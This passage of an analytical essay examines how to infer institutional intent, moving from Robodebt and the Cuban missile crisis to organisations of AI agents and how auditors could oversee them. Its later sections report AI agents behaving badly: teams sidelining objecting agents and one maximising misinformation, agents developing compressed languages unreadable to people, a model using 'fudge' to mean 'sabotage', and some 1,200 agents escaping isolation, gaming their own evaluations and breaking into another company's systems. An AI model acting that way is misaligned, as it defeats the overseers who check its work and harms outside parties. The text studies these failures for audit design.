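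Ministers initially said the scheme's purpose was to protect the integrity of the welfare system. When complaints grew, the government spoke of administrative errors and refining the scheme. After the scheme ended in 2020, a royal commission asked what the government had known and intended. Former ministers testified that their departments had not briefed them properly. Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when officials developed the scheme and later became prime minister, said it was distressing that senior officials had not passed on advice about its legal problems. Some of those officials said they had not understood how the scheme worked, and one former department head admitted to a lack of curiosity about whether it was lawful.

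In July 2023 the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described Robodebt as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Bant reports that Holmes found enough evidence of individual wrongdoing, including dishonesty and collusion, to justify civil action or prosecution in some cases, and put the details in a sealed chapter. Holmes attributed the officials' failure to pass on the legal advice to pressure from the government and Morrison to deliver budget savings. Morrison rejected the allegations against him. A separate inquiry found that 12 officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times.

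### Whether the scheme showed an intention or a blunder

Bant argues that the scheme itself showed what the Commonwealth of Australia knew, so nobody needs to decide which minister knew what. The scheme calculated debts from average incomes and targeted people on benefits, whose incomes are often unstable, so it was certain to produce false debts. Since the government kept these features throughout, she concludes that it knowingly pursued people for money they did not owe. She infers that the purpose was to raise revenue, and she thinks the harsh collection methods were part of the design, because the scheme would have raised much less if most people had been able to challenge it.

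One could object that this turns negligence into intention. A woman may know that a dish contains peanuts and that her guest is allergic to them, yet serve it because she fails to connect the two facts. She has been careless, perhaps unforgivably, but she did not mean to make anyone ill. In a government, the people who know the formula may never meet those who know how claimants live. Murphy similarly said of Robodebt that proving ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable is different from proving they knew the scheme was unlawful. Bant's claim that the defect was obvious shows at most that somebody should have noticed it.

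The objection is strong for the scheme's first weeks and much weaker for its later years. An organisation that continues a practice after repeated signs of harm can no longer say that it did not see the connection. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard appeals, found five times that debts based on averaging were unlawful. The government did not appeal against any of the tribunal's first-level decisions reducing or cancelling a debt. Since the tribunal published only its decisions on further appeal, these rulings stayed out of public view. In 2019, when two people took their cases to the Federal Court, the government withdrew their debts. It conceded that averaging was unlawful only shortly before the second case was due for trial, years after it had learned of the problem.

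But a government can know about false debts without wanting them. On Edelman's distinction, the false debts might have been a means of raising money or only a foreseen result of looking for real overpayments cheaply. Suppose the government had been offered a free and instant way to tell which debts were false. It would have accepted if it wanted only the money people really owed, and refused if it wanted money from any source. The checks it actually removed took officials time on each case, so removing them fits a government that wanted savings and did not care enough whether the debts were real.

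That is still a serious charge. Bant defines recklessness as going ahead with something despite knowing of a risk that makes it unreasonable, and the evidence for it is good. She also argues, more tentatively, that the scheme was predatory, meaning its purpose was to exploit people who could not defend themselves. The evidence for this is weaker. It would be much stronger if, for example, a budget forecast had counted on income from people who owed nothing but were unlikely to appeal.

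Bant's rule that an organisation must prove its mistakes makes sense in a trial, because the organisation has the records and the person suing it does not. Outside a courtroom, an organisation may have made a mistake even if it fails to prove it. Where one draws the boundary of the system also matters, because the tribunal that cancelled the debts was part of the same Commonwealth that issued them. Bant accepts that one organisation can show different states of mind through different systems. So "the Commonwealth knew" may be true of both the debt scheme and the tribunal, while "the Commonwealth meant to collect false debts" is true, if at all, only of the scheme.

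Bant thinks her theory would also apply to the British Post Office, which for about 20 years accused the people running its branches of theft and fraud based on a faulty accounting program, Horizon. The argument from design is weaker in that case because Horizon was supposed to add up correctly, and its errors were not visible in its basic plan as Robodebt's were in its formula. The evidence about the Post Office's state of mind therefore has to come almost entirely from how it responded when people told it the figures were wrong.

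### The estimate of 19 September 1962

Intelligence analysts have to judge what a state intends before it acts, usually without being able to question anyone who works for it. In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union was sending large quantities of weapons to Cuba. On 19 September, the American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that the weapons were mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government against an American attempt to overthrow it. They acknowledged that the Soviet Union would gain a considerable military advantage from placing medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles on the island. But they thought this was unlikely, because it would not fit Soviet practice and would show a far greater willingness to take risks than the Soviet Union had shown before.

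The first missiles had already arrived. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed their launch sites, and President Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. He announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, defended it in a 1964 article for other intelligence officers. He argued that his analysts had correctly seen how dangerous the move would be for the Soviet Union, and that Khrushchev had misjudged the situation. This defence has some merit, since a forecast that an event is unlikely is not refuted when the event happens once, and the agencies had received many false reports of missiles in Cuba. But it also shows that the analysts had interpreted Khrushchev charitably, assuming he would show the judgement they would have shown in his place.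 They might have been fairly accurate about Soviet aims and still have made a wrong forecast, because they were mistaken about how those aims would turn into a decision.

The director of the CIA, John McCone, had suspected the truth in August. The Soviet Union was installing anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba, and he reasoned that they would be most useful for keeping American planes from seeing something more important. He correctly inferred the aim from the means, but the anti-aircraft missiles could also have been there to protect Cuba from an air attack, as the estimate supposed. Only photographs could confirm either account, and for more than a month before 14 October the United States avoided flying spy planes over the part of Cuba where the sites were, partly for fear of losing one.

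### Three ways to explain what a state does

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison used the Cuban missile crisis to compare three ways of explaining a government's actions. He argued that people who explain foreign policy usually rely on the *rational actor* model without noticing it, treating a state as one person who has aims, considers the options and picks the best. In his *organisational process* model, a government's actions are the outputs of large organisations that follow established routines. In his *governmental politics* model, they result from bargaining among officials who have different jobs, interests and amounts of influence.

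The rational actor model is most successful at explaining which kind of missile the Soviet Union sent to Cuba. The Soviet Union sent troops and short-range nuclear weapons, which might have been enough to deter an invasion. But it also sent missiles that could reach much of the United States, and these make more sense as a cheap way to reduce the American lead in long-range weapons.

The model of a single rational planner poorly explains the appearance of the launch sites in Cuba. The operation depended on secrecy, yet the crews did little to camouflage the sites until the Americans had found them. They also laid the sites out in the same pattern as those in the Soviet Union, which American analysts recognised. According to Allison's organisational model, the crews built the sites as they had always built them at home, where they had never needed to hide them. This explanation is simpler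 than the idea that Khrushchev wanted the Americans to see the missiles, which an observer who assumed a single rational planner might conclude.

Bargaining among officials best explains why the United States chose a blockade. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first leaned towards bombing the missile sites, and the military chiefs continued to press for an attack. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the president's brother Robert came to favour a blockade, and their case grew stronger when the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. If different officials had taken part, or the air force had been more confident, the United States might have bombed the sites even though its interests were the same.

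Each of Allison's models makes a different assumption about what work on inferring goals from behaviour calls the planner, the process that turns aims into actions. The same photograph can therefore support different conclusions about Soviet aims, depending on the model. The models are compatible, since Khrushchev could choose to send the missiles and leave the building of the sites to routine. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison made too much of bureaucratic bargaining, because a president chooses his advisers and can overrule them. This objection is fair for the blockade, which Kennedy had to approve, but less persuasive for the camouflage, which nobody in Moscow seems to have supervised closely.

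### Why other governments look more united than they are

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis found that decision-makers tend to see other governments as more centralised, planned and coordinated than they are. Decision-makers underestimate how often a foreign government's action results from a compromise, a misunderstanding or a subordinate who ignored orders, partly because they see the action but not the arguments that preceded it. They then look for a plan that would explain the action, although they know that much of what their own government does follows no such plan.

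On 27 October 1962, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot. Kennedy called this an escalation by the other side, but Soviet officers in Cuba had given the order without Moscow's permission. The same day, another U-2 got lost near the North Pole and strayed over Soviet territory. Kennedy knew this was an accident, but Khrushchev had no way to know, and wrote to him that the Soviet Union might easily have taken the plane for a bomber on its way to attack.

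Jervis chose his historical cases because they were instructive, so they do not show how often observers wrongly see a plan. Sometimes observers are right to see one. The Soviet leadership deliberately sent missiles to Cuba and carefully concealed its decision, and in September the American analysts underestimated how much planning was behind Soviet actions.

His finding is also a reason for caution about systems intentionality. Bant reads Robodebt's formula, its penalties, the longer reach of its debt collectors and the government's tactics in court as parts of one coordinated design. They fit together well, but different offices may have introduced them at different times for their own reasons, and they would have looked the same either way to someone who received a demand. Investigators would need the files to tell whether they formed a single plan. They could check, for instance, whether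 the lawyers who decided not to appeal had discussed the effect on the scheme's revenue.

### What the investigators could see

The royal commission on Robodebt could compel witnesses to testify and departments to hand over documents, so it could find out that legal advice existed, who had read it and who had failed to pass it on. A court hearing a case like the college's can examine similar material. Gordon's list of useful evidence includes staff scripts, pay and promotion criteria, complaint handling, audit results and the default settings of automated programs. These show what a system responds to, which is often more informative than what its managers say.

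A person who received a Robodebt letter could see only a sum of money and a date by which to pay. The tribunal's first decisions were unpublished, so she could not find out that other people had challenged the same calculation and won. She could not tell from the letter whether the government had made a mistake about her, made the same mistake about everyone, or stopped caring whether it was mistaken.

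In October 1962, American analysts had photographs of the missiles in Cuba and technical manuals that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer, had passed to the West. From these they could identify the type of missile and estimate when the missiles would be ready to fire, but they had to guess why the Soviet Union had put them there. Historians now have far more evidence, including Kennedy's secret recordings of his meetings, in which advisers change their minds.

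Observers with good access can still miss the fact that matters most. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. For years, most people outside the two governments did not know this. They believed Khrushchev had withdrawn his missiles in return for little more than a promise not to invade Cuba, so it was natural to conclude that he would back down when threatened. Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, published in 1969, obscured the bargain. Twenty years later its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted that the diaries it was based on had been explicit about the deal, and that he had changed the text to hide it.

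## Institutions in which AI systems do much of the deciding

People wrote, kept and edited the evidence about the Cuban missile crisis, so one editor was able to hide a deal for twenty years. An organisation whose members are AI systems could record every message they exchange. But people may be unable to read those messages, and the systems' aims may be harder to know than those of Kennedy's advisers.

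List argues that corporations and AI systems can both be goal-directed agents without being human, and that both can do great good or harm. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, in which the hardware is social instead of electronic. He borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for procedures, such as voting systems, that work like programs but run on people.

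List also notes that people constitute a group agent, whereas they usually only cause an AI system to exist, by designing it and putting it into operation. A company made up of people cannot change its attitudes unless some member contributes something different. If the members are AI systems, the company's attitudes could change because two programs exchanged messages, even though its owners, managers and regulators did nothing new. This makes it harder to treat "the company intends to expand" as shorthand for what certain people intend, since those people may have no view on expansion.

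### Teams that did better business and behaved worse

Researchers can compare what a team of AI agents does with what one agent does alone on the same job. They can't exactly compare a company with one employee this way, because no employee could do the company's whole job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of agents running on the same language model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested.

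Ten of the tasks were for a consultancy. In each, a client had a commercial problem based on a case in which an American federal agency had acted against a company. One client was a bank that wanted to increase its profits from consumer loans by 25% and mentioned that lower-income households and some minority communities brought in the most revenue per dollar lent. This task was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. The team's members had jobs such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern. They emailed each other, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their deliberations before writing.

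In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coders, who approved each other's work. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views than true ones. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

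Other language models graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, which here means keeping to the principles that Anthropic publishes and trains its models to follow. For the programs, Shen and colleagues measured views, false stories, costs and missed cases of sepsis directly. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1, with an older and a newer Claude model:

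| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the teams did better at business and behaved less ethically than single agents in all three settings. In the consultancy, single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but this explains only about a fifth of the ethics gap. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the original scale from 1 to 7, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers left out refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them gave the teams an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72, though only one person rated each proposal.

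The gap depends on the model. With Opus 4.5 it almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but it didn't shrink at all in the news task. Two of OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, but this was because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send their emails in the right format. Better training of individual models can therefore improve a team, but not reliably.

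Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. When a manager splits up a job, each agent sees a narrow task, and anything the manager leaves out of the instructions tends to get lost. Agents that searched the web or projected the bank's income did not consider whom the loans might harm. Agents with broader roles raised concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

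A team that works around objectors in this way can be much less likely to refuse than any of its members. Suppose that each agent would refuse an improper request half the time, independently of the others. A team of five that carries on with whoever is willing refuses only if all five do, which happens in one case out of 32. In much the same way, Wells Fargo lost the employees who objected to its sales practices.

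The agents were also too obliging, and tended to add warnings to a colleague's bad idea instead of rejecting it. One team's plan for the bank focused on postcodes with household incomes below $45,000. Some agents had raised ethical concerns, so the plan also included a scheme for documenting a business justification in case regulators asked.

### A different goal or a lost constraint

It is tempting to conclude that the teams wanted profit more than the single agents did. But one of the news teams suggests another explanation. The client had asked for at least 5 million views, with false stories making up less than 5% of the recommendations. One agent wrote a description of the program that included limiting misinformation among its goals, though it relaxed the target to 20%. A different agent wrote the code, which gave each article the score

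0.7 × misinformation + 0.3 × confidence

and recommended the articles with the highest scores. If the confidence is 0.8, an article that looks false (0.9 for misinformation) scores 0.87, while one that looks true (0.1) scores only 0.31. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were false, and the recommendations drew 4.1 million views. A single agent's program lowered an article's score if it looked false. Its recommendations were 20% false and drew 2.7 million views.

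Shen and colleagues blame the division of labour, because neither agent could see the other's work. The formula is also an odd choice for a team that wanted views, because it does not estimate them. It brought in views only because false stories happened to be popular in this collection. The coder may have confused a list of articles to investigate with a list to recommend.

Other behaviour looks more like a choice. Shen and colleagues describe an agent that devised a strategy of maximising misinformation and asked another agent on its team to approve it. The second agent had developed a more balanced method but approved the strategy anyway. However, one agent devising a strategy does not make it the team's aim.

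An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by writing the ethical constraint into every agent's instructions. The team's conduct should then improve and stay better if the team had only lost the constraint. If it had come to pursue profit as an aim of its own, it should look for another harmful way to make money when one is blocked. Shen and colleagues mention that simple reviews did not close the gap, but they don't report those results. For now, a lost constraint is the better explanation, since the transcripts show how the team lost it.

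On either explanation, the experiment shows that a group can behave very differently from how its members would alone, even if they are all the same model. It does not show that the teams were group agents. To show that, observers would have to be able to predict from a single goal how a team responded to many changes in its situation, as in the causal test of collective agency.

### Reviewers whom nobody can leave out

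Human institutions separate duties and appoint auditors so that they don't have to rely only on everyone's good character. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, applied the same principle to a system of agents that writes documents. An agent called the Composer drafts a text from a set of sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100 for clarity, coherence and completeness, and sends it back if the score is too low, usually below 85. The Critic has to judge the text without referring to the sources, so Waites gave it no command for opening them.

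The system took on 474 small projects and completed 327. The Corroborator rejected 381 of the 733 documents it checked. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by about 25 points on average between the first draft and the last.

In one project, the Composer had to summarise the main themes of a body of research using only a list of search results. It first invented some themes, which the Corroborator rejected. The Composer then asked for clarification, and next produced a bare bibliography, which the Critic scored at 28. On the fourth attempt, although nobody had instructed it to refuse, it declined to invent a synthesis and proposed four alternatives, which the Critic scored at 85.

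Both Waites's system and Shen and colleagues' teams included agents who could object. Members of Shen and colleagues' consultancy could stop emailing a colleague who raised concerns, but in Waites's system the Composer cannot avoid the Corroborator, because no draft reaches the Critic without the Corroborator's approval. This difference may explain why objections had more effect in Waites's system, but Waites did not test that explanation by comparing the system with a single agent or a different structure.

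Some of the improvement in scores results from the procedure itself, since the system keeps revising a draft until the Critic is satisfied. A writer who made random changes until a draft passed would also appear to improve. The nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents, which Waites takes as a sign of real quality control, could also result from accepting documents at random. The system also drafted the paper about itself, using theories of institutional design, so those theories may have influenced its refusal. Waites acknowledges this possibility and reports an earlier refusal that occurred without access to them.

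Reviewers also help less if they all run on the same model. Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents that seem independent may share the same systematic errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence. Suppose two reviewers each miss one false claim in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if they are copies that miss the same claims, one in ten will still get past both, so the second reviewer doesn't catch any more than the first.

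### Running an institution again

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that records every message and action in a team of AI systems. Researchers can return to any moment, edit a message or replace an agent, and let the team carry on from there. Historians cannot rerun the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with a different defence secretary.

Being able to run copies of a system makes it much easier to test what the system is trying to do. An auditor could try 1,000 budgets on copies of an automated agency, whereas nobody can try 1,000 taxes on a country. She could also measure how much one fact affected a single decision, which a human clerk could not reliably report about a decision made months earlier. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the auditor would need to rerun the decision many times. Suppose she reruns a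 woman's claim 100 times without a payslip and 100 times with one, and the agency refuses it 60 times without the payslip and 5 times with it. She can then report that the missing payslip raised the chance of refusal from about 5% to about 60%.

Reruns can't show how real applicants would react to a new rule, because they use recorded ones. AI agents might also behave differently in a copy of the agency if they could tell it from the real one. The records may also leave out what happens outside the organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that as organisations' agents start dealing with each other, failures can come from interactions that no single organisation can control. If applicants use AI agents to submit their claims, the benefits agency may have records only of what its own systems did.

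### Records that nobody can read

A complete record may be too long to read. Waites's 474 projects cost $149 in total and used about 222 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Of these, 83% were text that the system had already processed and stored. The remaining 40 million tokens amount to about 30 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250 working days to finish them. An auditor could have another AI system summarize them, but she would then need a way to check the summary.

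The agents may also stop writing in a language that people understand. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which two agents must save an invented alien patient. One agent can see the symptoms and give treatment, while the other has the instructions. They exchange messages under a limit on the total number of characters. The researchers ran the game 120 times, with 15 rounds each, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

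The agents kept using English when they had a limit of 2,000 characters. When the limit was 150 characters and they could confer between rounds, they often developed compressed languages that people could not follow. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model trained on English, rose on average from 320 to about 1,700. The agents could combine the parts of these languages into new expressions and still understand each other, so the languages were more than lists of abbreviations.

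The game put the agents under heavy pressure to be brief, which many offices would not. The researchers also replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen the team's earlier messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the team agreed on its terms. Newcomers still learned the language, including weaker models that had failed to invent one themselves. An auditor with the same records is in a similar position to Quine's linguist and, with another model's help, could probably work out much of the code.

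It may be harder for her to learn the code by joining in. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had pairs play a communication game. Pairs of people came to understand each other better and with shorter messages, as did pairs of AI systems, but mixed pairs did not. When the researchers prompted the models to write messages as short as people's, the mixed pairs were still less accurate.

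Some AI agents communicate by passing each other part of their internal numerical state instead of words. This carries more information than text, but nobody else can read the exchange, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out. Ordinary words can mislead an auditor too. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a report that o3, an OpenAI model, consistently used words like "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning. The paper proposes testing agents on shared events and restricting them to terms they apply in the same way. In an experiment with language models, this reduced disagreement by 51%. However, agents that agree with each other about "fudge" can still mislead everyone else, so an auditor would have to take the test as well.

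Records can become useless even if every message is in plain English. The Inca kept records on khipus, sets of knotted cords, many of which have outlasted the institutions in which people could read them. Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, argues that the same could happen to the records of institutions that spread their decisions over many models, programs and people. An archive might hold every instruction, document and approval connected with a refused claim, yet a later reader might be unable to tell which of them belonged to the same decision, or whether an official who opened the file had approved the refusal or only looked at it.

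Tallam distinguishes missing, ambiguous and structurally unreadable evidence. Keeping more logs helps only with missing evidence. To keep the rest readable, an institution should record who asked for each decision, on whose authority the system acted, and which version of the software ran. It should also record which evidence the system used, which it had but did not use, and which it could not open. This would matter to an applicant who was refused benefits while her payslip was in the agency's archive, since the record would show whether the system opened the payslip before refusing her or couldn't open it because two databases were not connected.

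Tallam, who works at an AI company, supports this with argument rather than an experiment. The comparison with khipus is imperfect because an agency that has kept its old software in working order can run it again, while nobody can bring back an Inca record-keeper. If the software belonged to a supplier who has since withdrawn it, the agency can do little more than study the records that remain, as archaeologists do with khipus.

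### Members whose own aims are uncertain

An auditor can assume that a human clerk wants her salary, dislikes trouble and would rather not harm people for no reason. Nobody, including the company that trained it, can assume as much about a language model. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on the wrong aims. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR doubted Anthropic's method but agreed that the risk was low.

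A low risk of catastrophe does not show that the models have the right aims, since they could simply be unable to do much damage. The review also concerned catastrophes, and a model with a slight preference for closing files quickly could refuse thousands of eligible people without causing one.

AI agents can also develop aims together. Törnberg recounts a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up their work and organised attempts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how the evaluations worked.

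Törnberg says the agents' coordination produced shared objectives beyond their assigned tasks. This does not make the 1,200 agents a group agent. If each wanted a high score for itself, they resembled List's strikers, who act together but remain separate agents. The case for group agency would be stronger if the effort had continued with new agents who had nothing to gain from it individually.

### Whether institutions will still need people

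*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems can do people's work better or more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to do what people want. These losses of control could also reinforce each other, for example if automated firms use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour further automation.

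An institution's selected functions are the effects that help keep it in existence. A benefits agency persists partly because it serves people who vote, pay taxes and staff its offices. If the state stopped depending on these people, serving them might no longer explain why the agency persisted, though its official goals could stay the same for years.

The financial pressure to automate could be strong. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that the computing cost of a given AI task is falling at least fourfold a year. If it kept falling fourfold a year, casework that now costs £10 million a year in computing would cost about £2,400 a year in six years. They add that tasks still requiring people would become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate those too. But they also take seriously the view that AI will be a "normal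 technology", which spreads slowly enough for societies to adapt.

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can have power without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments try hard to please them because they vote. People could likewise own the automated firms, elect the government and decide what both should aim for. Törnberg recommends this kind of arrangement, in which people keep authority over purposes and acceptable risks, and AI agents choose the methods.

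But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and votes matter only as long as officials and soldiers respect the result. States that live on oil revenue are comparable, though imperfectly, because they depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. Some treat their citizens badly, but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, does not. This suggests that institutions can keep serving people they need less, provided those people secured their rights beforehand. Norway's example is weaker evidence about a state whose officials and soldiers are also machines.

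### An audit of the automated benefits agency

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its clerks with AI caseworkers, all running on one supplier's model. For each claim, a manager agent assigns one agent to read the documents, another to assess entitlement and a third to forecast spending. A reviewer agent then signs the decision. A board of five people has told the manager agent to pay everyone who is entitled and to stay within the budget. Over a year, the share of entitled applicants whom the agency refuses rises from 10% to 30%.

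An auditor receives the full records and a working copy of the agency. She reruns 10,000 old claims from people she knows were entitled to payment. In the records, she sees that the manager agent told the document reader about the budget but not about the duty to pay. When she adds this duty to every agent's instructions, wrongful refusals fall to 12%.

She then lets the copy run for a simulated year. If wrongful refusals stay near 12% and spending goes over budget, the agency had probably only lost a constraint. If instead the agents start to demand sworn statements and certified translations, and wrongful refusals climb back to 30%, something in the agency is holding refusals or spending steady. She can raise the budget to see which it is, and replace one agent at a time to find out where the pressure comes from.

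| Question | What she can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agency hold anything steady? | Whether refusals or spending recover after each change she tries | Whether they would recover after other changes |
| Which agent causes the refusals? | How the refusal rate changes when she replaces an agent or edits a message | What that agent was aiming at, since several aims may fit |
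| What did the agents tell each other? | Which messages led to which actions | What they meant by terms that never affected an action |
| Why did the agency refuse one applicant? | How much a missing document raised the chance of refusal | Almost everything, if the supplier has withdrawn the model |
| Would the real agency behave like the copy? | Whether the copy reproduces past decisions | How new applicants would respond, and whether the agents can recognise a test |
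| Did the board intend the refusals? | What the board ordered and which reports it received | Whether its members understood the reports or welcomed the result |

She can learn more about the board by giving it her findings and the corrected instructions, which are very easy to adopt. If the board adopts them and accepts the higher spending, it probably never wanted the refusals. If it keeps the old instructions, how a program divided up the work no longer explains the continued refusals.
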